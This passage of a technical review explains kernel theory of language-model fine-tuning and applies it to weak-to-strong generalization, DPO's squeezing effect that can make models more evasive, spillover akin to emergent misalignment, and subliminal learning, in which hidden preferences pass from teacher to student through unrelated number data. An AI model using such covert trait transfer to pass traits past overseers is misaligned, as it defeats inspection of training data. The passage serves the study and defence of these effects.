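The same mathematics therefore predicts that the student will either correct or copy a teacher's mistake, depending on the mistake's eigenvalue. There is some reason to expect human mistakes to have high eigenvalues. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, particularly if they learn from human text. What a person would say could then be one of the strongest patterns in the model's kernel, and a student could fit human labels by learning that pattern instead of the truth. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting what weaker models say, so the experiments may make the problem look easier than it is.

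Early stopping can also keep the student from learning things the supervisor got right. In the earlier example, the exception for dangerous requests was a weak mode. Even if people label those requests correctly, a student that stops early enough to avoid learning the labelers' scattered mistakes will also miss most of the exception. Oliveira and Paquette find this conflict in targets that mix simple and complex patterns, where different modes can require incompatible stopping times.

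Li and Cai give the exact condition on the teacher's errors for a student that learns the closest function it can represent. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teacher's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the teacher's error.

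Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabeled data can reveal which case applies. In the flattery example, the second mode might be tact, which belongs in the correct score. The labels and the trained student would be the same, but the student would now be right to learn that mode. Li and Cai construct two such situations, and training on a supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. No method without correct labels can do better than a coin toss in both.

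A few correct labels may be enough to choose the best weighting of several supervisors, because a researcher has to estimate fewer unknown quantities than there are supervisors, regardless of the student's size. Researchers can therefore measure the condition where people can establish the right answer with enough effort, as they can for many factual questions. This helps less where people disagree about the right answer.

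Unbalanced data can produce systematic mistakes too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers tasks such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. It treats fine-tuning as linear regression on the model's gradients. If atypical images, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's and the student's data, the student does better than the teacher once it has enough labels. If they aren't, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two proportions. A supervisor who learned to judge everyday requests but has to label mostly unusual ones might cause a similar problem. On several image benchmarks, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved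 the results.

### Tests on language models

Burns and colleagues tested whether the outcome depends on how easily the student can learn the teacher's errors. They first trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, a setup close to that of the theorems. Each teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers perfectly, and it improved on the teacher very little. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to make them no more accurate than the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

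They then fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. Students learned mistakes confined to the longest prompts much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every prompt, followed by "What do you think?", which made copying the teacher trivial. The average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the extra loss term for confidence.

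The experiments also support the theorem's account of early stopping. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment, and when they used the teacher's labels to choose when to stop, they lost 10 of the 15 points. More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

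So there is direct evidence from language models that the teacher's accuracy doesn't determine what the student learns, and that students copy easily learned mistakes. This evidence is weaker as a test of the theory, because the researchers made mistakes easy or hard to learn by design, or watched how fast students learned them, instead of calculating how easy they would be to learn from the student's gradients before training. Most of the tasks also had clear correct answers. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why students recovered so much less of the gap in reward modeling. One possible explanation is that the teacher's judgments of what people prefer contained easily learned mistakes.

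## Measurements of how nearly linear fine-tuning is

Kernel theory applies to fine-tuning only if the model's gradients change little during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the idealized limit where this holds. Fine-tuning may come closer to that limit because it starts from a network that already has useful features.

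### How a kernel can contain a persona

An empirical kernel reflects what the network has learned, which could include a persona. The critics' point that kernel theory has no personas in it therefore holds for an idealized kernel, but not necessarily for an empirical one.

Suppose one weight, s, controls how strongly an assistant enacts a careless persona. It shifts the answer to prompt x toward the bad kind by s·g(x), where g(x) measures how much the persona affects answers to that prompt. The gradient with respect to s is g(x), so this weight adds g(x)g(x′) to the kernel for prompts x and x′. If g is 3 on both medical and political prompts, it adds 9 to their similarity. Suppose the other weights add 1 to the similarity between two medical prompts and 0 to the similarity between a medical and a political prompt. The similarities are then 10 and 9, so training that shifts the medical answers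 by 1 shifts the political ones by 0.9. This is the earlier two-feature example with a = 3 and the persona as the shared feature. In a real model, a persona would involve many weights, whose contributions to the kernel add up in the same way.

The direct evidence that measured kernels contain learned features comes only from small networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites work by Lin on networks trained to do modular arithmetic. The strongest eigenmodes of these networks' measured kernels line up with families of wave-like features suited to the task.

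So the objection about personas doesn't rule out kernel theory. But a fixed kernel can describe only how a network strengthens a persona it already has, not how it creates a new one. The reply also gives little support to scaling theories. The 9 in the example has to be measured, because no theorem about eigenvalues, width or compute gives its value. Kernel theory provides only the formula that turns similarities into a prediction, and an engineer could use that formula without knowing any scaling law. A scaling theory would contribute more if it predicted how the persona's share of the kernel changes with model size or pretraining data, but none of the theorems in the earlier sections does this.

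### One step of fine-tuning

One update to a language model changes the probabilities of many tokens at once. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of an update into three factors. Given a prompt x, a model that gives one-token answers computes a score, or logit, for each possible token. It turns this list of logits, z(x), into probabilities π(x) by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The model then takes one gradient step with learning rate η on a training prompt x₁ whose target token is y₁.

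To first order, the log-probabilities on another prompt x change by

Δ log π(x) ≈ ∇log π(x) · Δθ, where Δθ = −η ∇L(x₁, y₁)

Here L is the loss, and all gradients are with respect to the weights θ. The weights affect both the log-probabilities and the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule splits each gradient in two:

∇log π(x) = A(x) ∇z(x)

∇L(x₁, y₁) = ∇z(x₁)ᵀ G(x₁, y₁)

A is the derivative of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits, and G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Substituting both into the first line gives

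Δ log π(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x₁) G(x₁, y₁)

The empirical kernel K(x, x₁) = ∇z(x)∇z(x₁)ᵀ is now a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. G is the residual, the gap between the model's prediction on x₁ and the target. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals π(x₁) minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. For each token, A takes the change in its logit and subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The omitted terms are of order η².

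The formula becomes simpler when there are only two tokens, *bad* and *good*, and the kernel is k for matching tokens and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of *bad* on a political prompt and q its probability on the medical prompt. If the training target is *bad*,

Δ log p ≈ 2ηk(1 − p)(1 − q)

The log-odds of *bad* on the political prompt, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by 2ηk(1 − q), whatever p is. A steady rise in the log-odds can therefore look like a sudden change in behavior. If p starts at 1%, three successive rises of 2 in the log-odds take it to 7%, 36% and 80%. A sharp jump in bad answers during fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the features have changed.

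For longer answers, each token's change is a sum of such terms over all the tokens in the training answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, a model's disposition to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It considers only the first token of the reply to keep the analysis manageable.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports experiments that support this account. In a network that classifies digits, one large training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly affected the output for an image of a 0. Ren then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to about 3 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers, and tracked the probabilities of other answers. Rephrasings of the trained answer became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical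 strings of words became steadily less likely. The formula explains both trends. While the residual is large, training raises the probability of the rephrasings because they are similar to the trained answer. This effect shrinks as the model learns that answer, and competition for probability then makes the rephrasings less likely. Ungrammatical strings are too dissimilar for the effect to raise their probability much. Ren tracked answers only to prompts from the training set, so these results don't show how answers on other topics changed.

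Adding up the effects of many training steps requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren assumes only that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable, so that training on x₁ keeps affecting the same inputs most. In the digit network, the kernel's size changed a lot during training while the rankings stayed fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with confirming this weaker assumption for language models. A company could use a stable ranking to predict which behaviors fine-tuning will change most, but not how much they will change.

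The formula also explains a failure of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. If DPO runs for too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely. Training against an answer reverses the sign of the residual, so every other answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the third. A step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, changes them to 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second answer loses about half its probability although training didn't target it. If the first answer is evasive, the second honest and the third an outright lie, training against the lie has made the model more evasive. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Experimenters had already noticed the failure, so this is another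 explanation after the fact, but it led to a simple change in training that improved the results.

### Where linearity held and where it failed

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed measurements for language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples of each class. They added a prompt to turn each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" after a movie review.

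They first ran kernel regression with the pretrained model's kernel, without any fine-tuning. Its accuracy was comparable to fine-tuning's on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one sentiment task, with 16 examples per class, kernel regression was 88.3% accurate and fine-tuning 89.0%. The kernel's accuracy is a forecast of fine-tuning's, because it uses only quantities available before training.

They also tested linearity directly, by putting the fine-tuned model's weights into the first-order expansion. They counted a task as linear if the expansion recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and separately checked how much the kernel had changed. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed every test. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half of the improvement is a lenient standard for predicting rare behavior. The test also needs the final weights, so it can't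 be used to forecast the result of fine-tuning.

The kernel consistently fell short of fine-tuning on five tasks. The largest gap was on TREC, which sorts questions by type. With 16 examples per class, the kernel got 56.0% right and fine-tuning got 80.3%. With 64, the kernel got 77.8% and fine-tuning got 93.2%. The other tasks included two in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompts caused the failures. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and some of the sentence pairs became ungrammatical when joined by "Maybe". When the researchers dropped the prompt and trained a new output layer instead, the gap grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3.

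They also prove a theorem that fits this pattern. If a pretrained network's error on the new task vanishes as the network gets wider, then fine-tuning a very wide network is linear, because a network that can already do the task needs only a small adjustment. Fine-tuning on deliberately wrong medical advice doesn't clearly meet this condition. A good assistant gives wrong answers a low probability, so the error starts out large and the weights may have to move further. Such training could still be nearly linear, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

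How nearly linear fine-tuning is also depends on the training recipe. On a task that sorts news by topic, kernel regression worked but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear, perhaps because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large. Adam also requires a different kernel. Early in training, it uses roughly the sign of each gradient component, so the right similarity between two inputs is the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. No fixed kernel is known to describe later training with Adam. LoRA makes fine-tuning less computationally demanding by learning only a small low-rank change to the weights. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent is linear, LoRA of high enough rank has nearly the same kernel.

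Preparatory training can also change the kernel. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) splits the kernel into two parts, only one of which changes when the output layer is trained first. A researcher forecasting the main run should therefore measure the kernel after any preparatory training.

### Stable direction in larger models

Wang, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models with about eight billion parameters each, while fine-tuning them with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text (*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, 2026). They compared the kernel before and during training by treating each table of similarities as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine of the angle between the lists. A cosine of 1 means that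 every similarity has grown or shrunk by the same factor. The cosine stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's overall size changed.

They prove that when the cosine stays near 1, training follows the original kernel on a clock that speeds up or slows down as the kernel grows or shrinks, plus an error. If the cosine never falls below 1 − ε, the error at each moment is at most

√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

times an upper limit on the change that the original kernel could produce. For a cosine of 0.99 this fraction is about 14%. That is reassuring for the strongest eigenmodes, but the change in a weak mode may be far below the limit, and the error could then be larger than the change itself.

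The cosine between the old and new kernels can also stay high when the similarity between topics changes a lot. In the earlier toy kernel, medical examples had a similarity of 0.5 with one another and 0.1 with the political question. Suppose the kernel covers 100 medical examples and one political question, and fine-tuning raises the 0.1 to 0.3. Kernel regression would then allow a political shift of up to 0.6 instead of 0.2. The cosine would still be 0.998, because nearly all the entries compare medical examples with one another. Researchers would have to report the similarities between topics separately to show whether a kernel is stable enough to predict spillover.

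Wang and colleagues used similarities between domains to choose training data. They started with 1,000 examples from a specialized field such as medicine or law and a large collection of general reasoning examples. They first kept the general examples whose content looked relevant, then ranked these by their average kernel similarity to the specialized ones and added the top 9,000 to the training data. This raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points and Qwen's by 5.1, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 for training on the specialized data alone. Adding randomly chosen general data also helped, but less. So a kernel measured before the main training run can help predict which data from one domain will improve performance in another. However, the experiment measured accuracy, and the method only had to rank the examples well, not predict how much any answer would change.

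### Holding the weights near their start

Instead of checking whether fine-tuning happens to be linear, a developer can try to make it so. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance of the weights from their starting values. For squared error and gradient descent, they prove that after training time t this distance is at most

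C (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where C depends on the initial error and on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Without the penalty, the limit becomes Ct and keeps growing. With it, the weights never move farther than C/λ. The gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation is then at most

b (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

The factor b is larger when the gradients change quickly as the weights move. This second limit keeps growing with training time even under a strong penalty, so it is of little use for long runs.

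The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). The table gives some of their results. The gap is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which measures how much their probabilities differ.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
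|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty generally made the model more linear, with little or no loss of accuracy up to λ = 10. A company could therefore give up a little performance for a model whose behavior is easier to calculate. On SST-2, however, lowering the penalty from its smallest nonzero value to zero let the weights move much farther while the gap shrank slightly, so how far the weights move is not a reliable measure of nonlinearity.

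The gaps on SST-2 are also large in absolute terms. A KL divergence of 0.54 arises, for example, when the fine-tuned model gives an answer 99% probability and the linear approximation gives it only 55%. Even with the strongest penalty, the gap is equivalent to 99% against 69%. Yet SST-2 was one of the tasks Malladi and colleagues found consistently linear. They trained on far fewer examples and scored the linear model by its accuracy, which doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Confidence matters for a disposition because a model that lies in 1% of its answers is very different from one that lies in 30%, even though both are most likely to answer honestly.

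Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel to estimate, before fine-tuning starts, how well it will go. They need only 32 training examples and, on one large dataset, about four minutes instead of nearly 13 hours. Across datasets, accuracy tended to be lower when the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest was higher. Measuring a kernel can therefore take little data and time, but the prediction is about average performance on the training task.

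### Longer training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that long enough training can gradually take a model out of the lazy regime, where the linear approximation works. They found that the approximation often described language models well after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and that the models' internal features changed little. They also cite evidence that supervised fine-tuning, the kind used in the medical experiment, is nearly linear. But prolonged training on problems that were hard for the original model could make it forget how to solve easier ones, and they think the likely cause is a large departure from the original features.

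They also tested a possible warning sign in a small network that classifies digits. It measures how well the starting kernel K matches the list of target labels y:

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The value is high when the target lies in the kernel's strong eigenmodes. When pretraining included few examples of some digits, the value for those digits was low, and the network took much longer to learn them. A researcher could also compute it for a set of fine-tuning answers. A low value would suggest that the network can't easily fit those answers with its existing features, so there would be less reason to trust a forecast from the starting kernel.

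In small networks trained from scratch, training that starts out nearly linear doesn't always stay that way. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, several theories explain this as a nearly linear phase followed by one in which the features change. One of them includes a proof that these two phases are separate in a class of networks trained with weight decay. If something similar happened in a language model, its behavior on new topics could change long after its training loss had mostly stopped falling.

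### What remains unmeasured

The language models in these studies range from 125 million parameters (RoBERTa-base) to about eight billion. The studies don't include frontier models, whose fine-tuning could be more linear because they already do most tasks well, or less linear because companies train them for longer. The studies also don't follow a model through a company's whole post-training process, which can combine several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers could measure the kernel again before each round, but they could then forecast only one round at a time, not predict at the outset how the finished assistant would behave.

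The most important gap in the linearity tests is prompts far from the fine-tuning data, since the tests mostly use inputs from the fine-tuning task. The error of the linear approximation varies by prompt because it depends on how the prompt's gradient changes as the weights move. If a model is fine-tuned on medical questions, small errors on those questions therefore don't imply small errors on political ones.

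Researchers could measure this by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the bad medical advice, putting the resulting weight change into the first-order expansion for a set of political prompts, and comparing the predicted probabilities with the fine-tuned model's actual probabilities. If the two disagreed badly, a fixed kernel would be unsuitable for predicting emergent misalignment, even if the model looked linear on medical prompts. If they agreed, researchers would still need to check whether the gradients measured before training could have predicted the weight change.

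## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning come close to the test just described. Researchers train a model on one kind of input and measure how its answers change on a completely different kind. They can compare that change with the direction that a theorem about gradients predicts.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls, but it came to prefer owls too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23–38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the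 remaining examples.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. When asked for its favorite animal, the original model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. The rate was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without an instruction to love cats, and 91.1% for a student whose teacher had that instruction.

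The effect is often weaker than this. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write that Cloud and colleagues found the effect on open-weight models for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed to the student in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models.

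### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss L, which could measure how reluctant it is to name the owl:

Δ = −η_T ∇L(θ₀)

The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on some other inputs, such as lists of numbers. Write J for the gradients of those outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's step has changed the outputs by JΔ, so with squared error the student's step is

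δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the two steps is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, changes by

∇L(θ₀) · δ = −(η/η_T) ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be positive. For cross-entropy loss another matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but it can't reverse the sign either.

The reason is easiest to see with a single number output. Let k be the kernel between that output and the trait, and set both step sizes to 1. If k is −0.1, training the teacher to have one more unit of the trait lowers its number output by 0.1. When a student with the same base model copies that drop, its trait changes by −0.1 times k, which is a rise of 0.01. The sign of k cancels because k is multiplied by itself. In a student with a different base model, the kernel might be +0.1, and copying the same drop would reduce the trait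 by 0.01.

The theorem gives a direction for the student's update but not its size. If the teacher's step barely changes the number outputs, JΔ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about owls. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) take the theorem to imply that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Its claim about the loss also assumes that the teacher took a single gradient step. After long training, Δ no longer points straight down the original gradient, so a student could move toward the teacher's weights without acquiring the trait.

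A bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't cover the famous experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed the teacher to love owls. The instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights, so teacher and student have identical weights and Δ is zero. The theorem does cover the versions in which the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to have the preference, at least when the fine-tuning is slight.

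### The chained kernel

Li and colleagues gave a more detailed account for small image networks, where Cloud and colleagues had found the same effect. The network turns an image x into features g(x). One output head computes scores for the ten digits, W_z g(x), and another computes extra "ghost" outputs, W_h g(x), that have no meaning. The teacher is trained only on labeled digits, but this changes the shared features and therefore the ghost outputs too. The student is trained to match those ghost outputs on random noise, without any digit images or labels.

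Suppose the teacher takes one step on one digit image and the student takes one step on one noise image. To first order, the student's digit scores on the digit image change by

Δz ≈ −η η_T MMᵀ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit scores, and

M = W_z K W_hᵀ

where K is the kernel of the shared features, measured between the digit image and the noise image. Reading from the right, Mᵀ gives the effect of the teacher's digit lesson on its ghost outputs, and M gives the effect of copying those outputs on the student's digit scores. For any vector v,

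v · MMᵀv = ‖Mᵀv‖² ≥ 0

Setting v to −∇ℓ, the direction that lowers the loss fastest, shows that the student's scores can't move against it. This is the same argument as before, written in terms of outputs instead of weights.

If the two networks start from different weights, the matrix on the right is no longer the transpose of the one on the left, and the guarantee does not hold. Li and colleagues tested this with a network of 100 hidden units and 20 ghost outputs. The teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

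| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, training only the shared features | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the ghost head | 8.37% |
| Different start | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

The first and fourth rows support the theory. The third is less informative, because training only the ghost head can't affect the digit scores under any theory.

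*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared start isn't necessary, contrary to what Li and colleagues conclude. In a similar setting, students still learned when their hidden layers started from new random weights, and even when a fully connected network taught a convolutional one, as long as the output heads were compatible. One likely reason is that if the heads are the same and there are enough ghost outputs to determine the features, a student that matches the ghost outputs must also match the features, and the digit head then gives the teacher's answers. The theorem still holds, since it shows only that a shared start is sufficient.

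The second prediction is that the number of ghost outputs limits how a single step can change the digit scores. M has one column per ghost output, so with three ghost outputs a step can move the scores in at most three independent directions. Accuracy rose sharply between one and ten ghost outputs and leveled off at around 83%. The limit is strict only for a single noise image. Different images give different M's, so many steps together can cover more directions. That may be why the limit was so weak in Qwen. A student that matched only two to five of the 3,584 coordinates of the cat-loving teacher's internal state still named the cat 50–63% of the time, though with one coordinate this fell to about 6%.

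The third prediction, that noise works better than real images, was correct. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to structured inputs making the kernel close to zero, but that seems wrong for their own network. With one hidden layer, each hidden unit that is active on both inputs adds the inputs' inner product plus 1 to the kernel, and two digit images usually overlap far more than a digit and random noise do. They also argue, more convincingly, that digit images all vary in similar ways and so reveal only part of what the teacher learned, while noise probes every direction.

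The order was similar in Qwen, where the cat rate was 90.8% after training on number sequences, 63.1% after training on answers to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. But the medical prompts were drawn from only 30 questions, so their lack of variety might explain the weak result just as well as their subject does.

### What survives over many steps

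Real teachers and students train for thousands of steps on many examples. Li and colleagues split the student's change at each step into three parts. The first keeps the form MMᵀ. The second comes from gradients that have drifted since the teacher used them, and the third from the teacher's training on other images. They assume, without proof, that the last two parts behave like noise and average out.

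In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained 100 teacher-student pairs of digit-reading networks with three ghost outputs each. At every step, they compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient that would have improved its digit reading. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so the gradients were nearly at right angles on average. The students still reached 55% accuracy at reading digits.

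That tiny overlap caused nearly all of the learning. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, or chance level, though the students matched the ghost outputs as well as before. A milder remedy, which held the student's ghost outputs near their starting values early in training, left accuracy at 49%. Removing the overlap requires the trait's gradient, so it works only against a trait that someone already suspects.

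The theorem's one-step account therefore describes training over many steps better than its proof guarantees. But Zhang and Chen found that as a teacher moved farther from the shared starting point, its students first learned more, then less as the linear approximation broke down.

They also used the theory to predict how much of a hidden behavior a student will pick up. They retrained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in a set of clothing images, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's scores on handwritten digits. The best linear estimate of the teacher's weight change from those scores is the smallest change that would produce them. They calculated what share of the push toward confusing trousers with sandals remains in that estimate. The share was about zero for convolutional networks, where students picked up about none of the teacher's confusion. It was 0.11 for a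 narrow fully connected network, where students picked up 41%, and 0.73 for a simulated quantum circuit, where they picked up 95%.

The calculation ranked the networks correctly but underestimated the amounts. It can be done before the student trains, but it requires having the teacher's weights and knowing which behavior to look for.

### A solvable model inside a language model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show how the theory could cover teachers that are given an instruction. They averaged the changes that "You love cats" makes to a model's internal activations to get a single steering vector. When they added this vector to the model without the instruction, the model produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing the vector from the instructed teacher almost eliminated the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student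 a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of the student's preference.

We can treat such a vector as a set of extra weights that are zero in the student and nonzero in the teacher. The two then share a starting point and differ by a displacement Δ, as the theorem requires.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a solvable model on this idea in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a known vector Δ that made it favor an animal. They then froze all the ordinary weights and trained only the student's own vector on the teacher's numbers. Early in training, the student's gradient points along FΔ, where F measures how strongly each direction of the vector affects the number predictions. FΔ can't point away from Δ, but it can be a badly distorted version of it.

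Let λ be the strength with which one direction affects the numbers (an eigenvalue of F). After k steps with learning rate η, the student has recovered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

of the teacher's vector in that direction. This is the familiar pattern in which strong modes come first. Given enough steps, the student recovers every direction that affects the numbers at all.

But students usually see only tokens sampled from the teacher, not its full probabilities. With N tokens, this sampling adds noise whose variance in each direction eventually grows to 1/(Nλ), so a direction with a hundredth of the effect on the numbers needs a hundred times as much data to reach the same precision.

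Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-7B. A student trained on full probabilities needed only 500 number sequences. After 10,000 steps, it had recovered 99% of the vector in the strongest group of directions and 77% in the weakest, and the cosine between its vector and the predicted one was 0.969. When the student was trained only on sampled tokens, its error fell at first and then rose as it began to fit the noise. The best stopping point was 100 steps with 500 sequences and 880 steps with 8,000. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, which suggests that the extra data mainly reduces noise.

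This is a much closer match between a solvable model and a language model than the digit experiments could provide. It also answers how a trait can pass when the student sees only sampled tokens, a question Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) raised in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. But the training was unusually simple. The student learned only one vector, the trait was defined as a vector, and the researchers kept it small so that the linear approximation would hold. They leave ordinary fine-tuning for later work.

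In ordinary fine-tuning, Blank and colleagues found that a student trained with plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, fitted the numbers well but didn't pick up the preference, whereas one trained with Adam did. They traced the failure to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominated the updates. Others have reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it. Chen and colleagues used plain gradient descent without trouble, perhaps because their student had none of those weights. These results are all consistent with the theorem, which doesn't specify the size of the effect, but there was no way to tell from it that the optimizer would matter so much.

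A much simpler test predicted which preferences would pass to students. Blank and colleagues added each of 16 animals' steering vectors to the untrained model and recorded how often it then named the animal. This frequency had a 0.75 correlation with the preference that students later acquired. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. To be useful here, a kernel calculation would have to predict better than this test.

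### Which data carry the trait

Several researchers have looked for the trait in particular tokens. Schrodi and colleagues point to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. In their estimate, these make up roughly 5–18% of all tokens, and leaving them out of the training loss removed most of the effect. Kernel theory fits this result well, because the student can learn about the trait from a token only if the trait changes the teacher's probabilities there, and the other tokens add only noise.

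The theory is also consistent with some of the effect's fragility. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys the signal. The theorem covers a student that imitates what the teacher would output after a given text, and shuffled numbers no longer match that output. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the effect, which is harder to explain with the theorem alone.

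Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, have a different theory, which doesn't need a shared start. It treats the logarithm of a model's probabilities as approximately linear in a set of hidden features. Their method starts from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and selects the pairs that suit a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the score for each pair. If s is an instruction such as "You love owls", x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the score is

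[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

A high score means the instruction makes the model favor the preferred answer more strongly, even if neither answer mentions owls. Training on the high-scoring pairs then pushes a model in the same direction as the instruction would.

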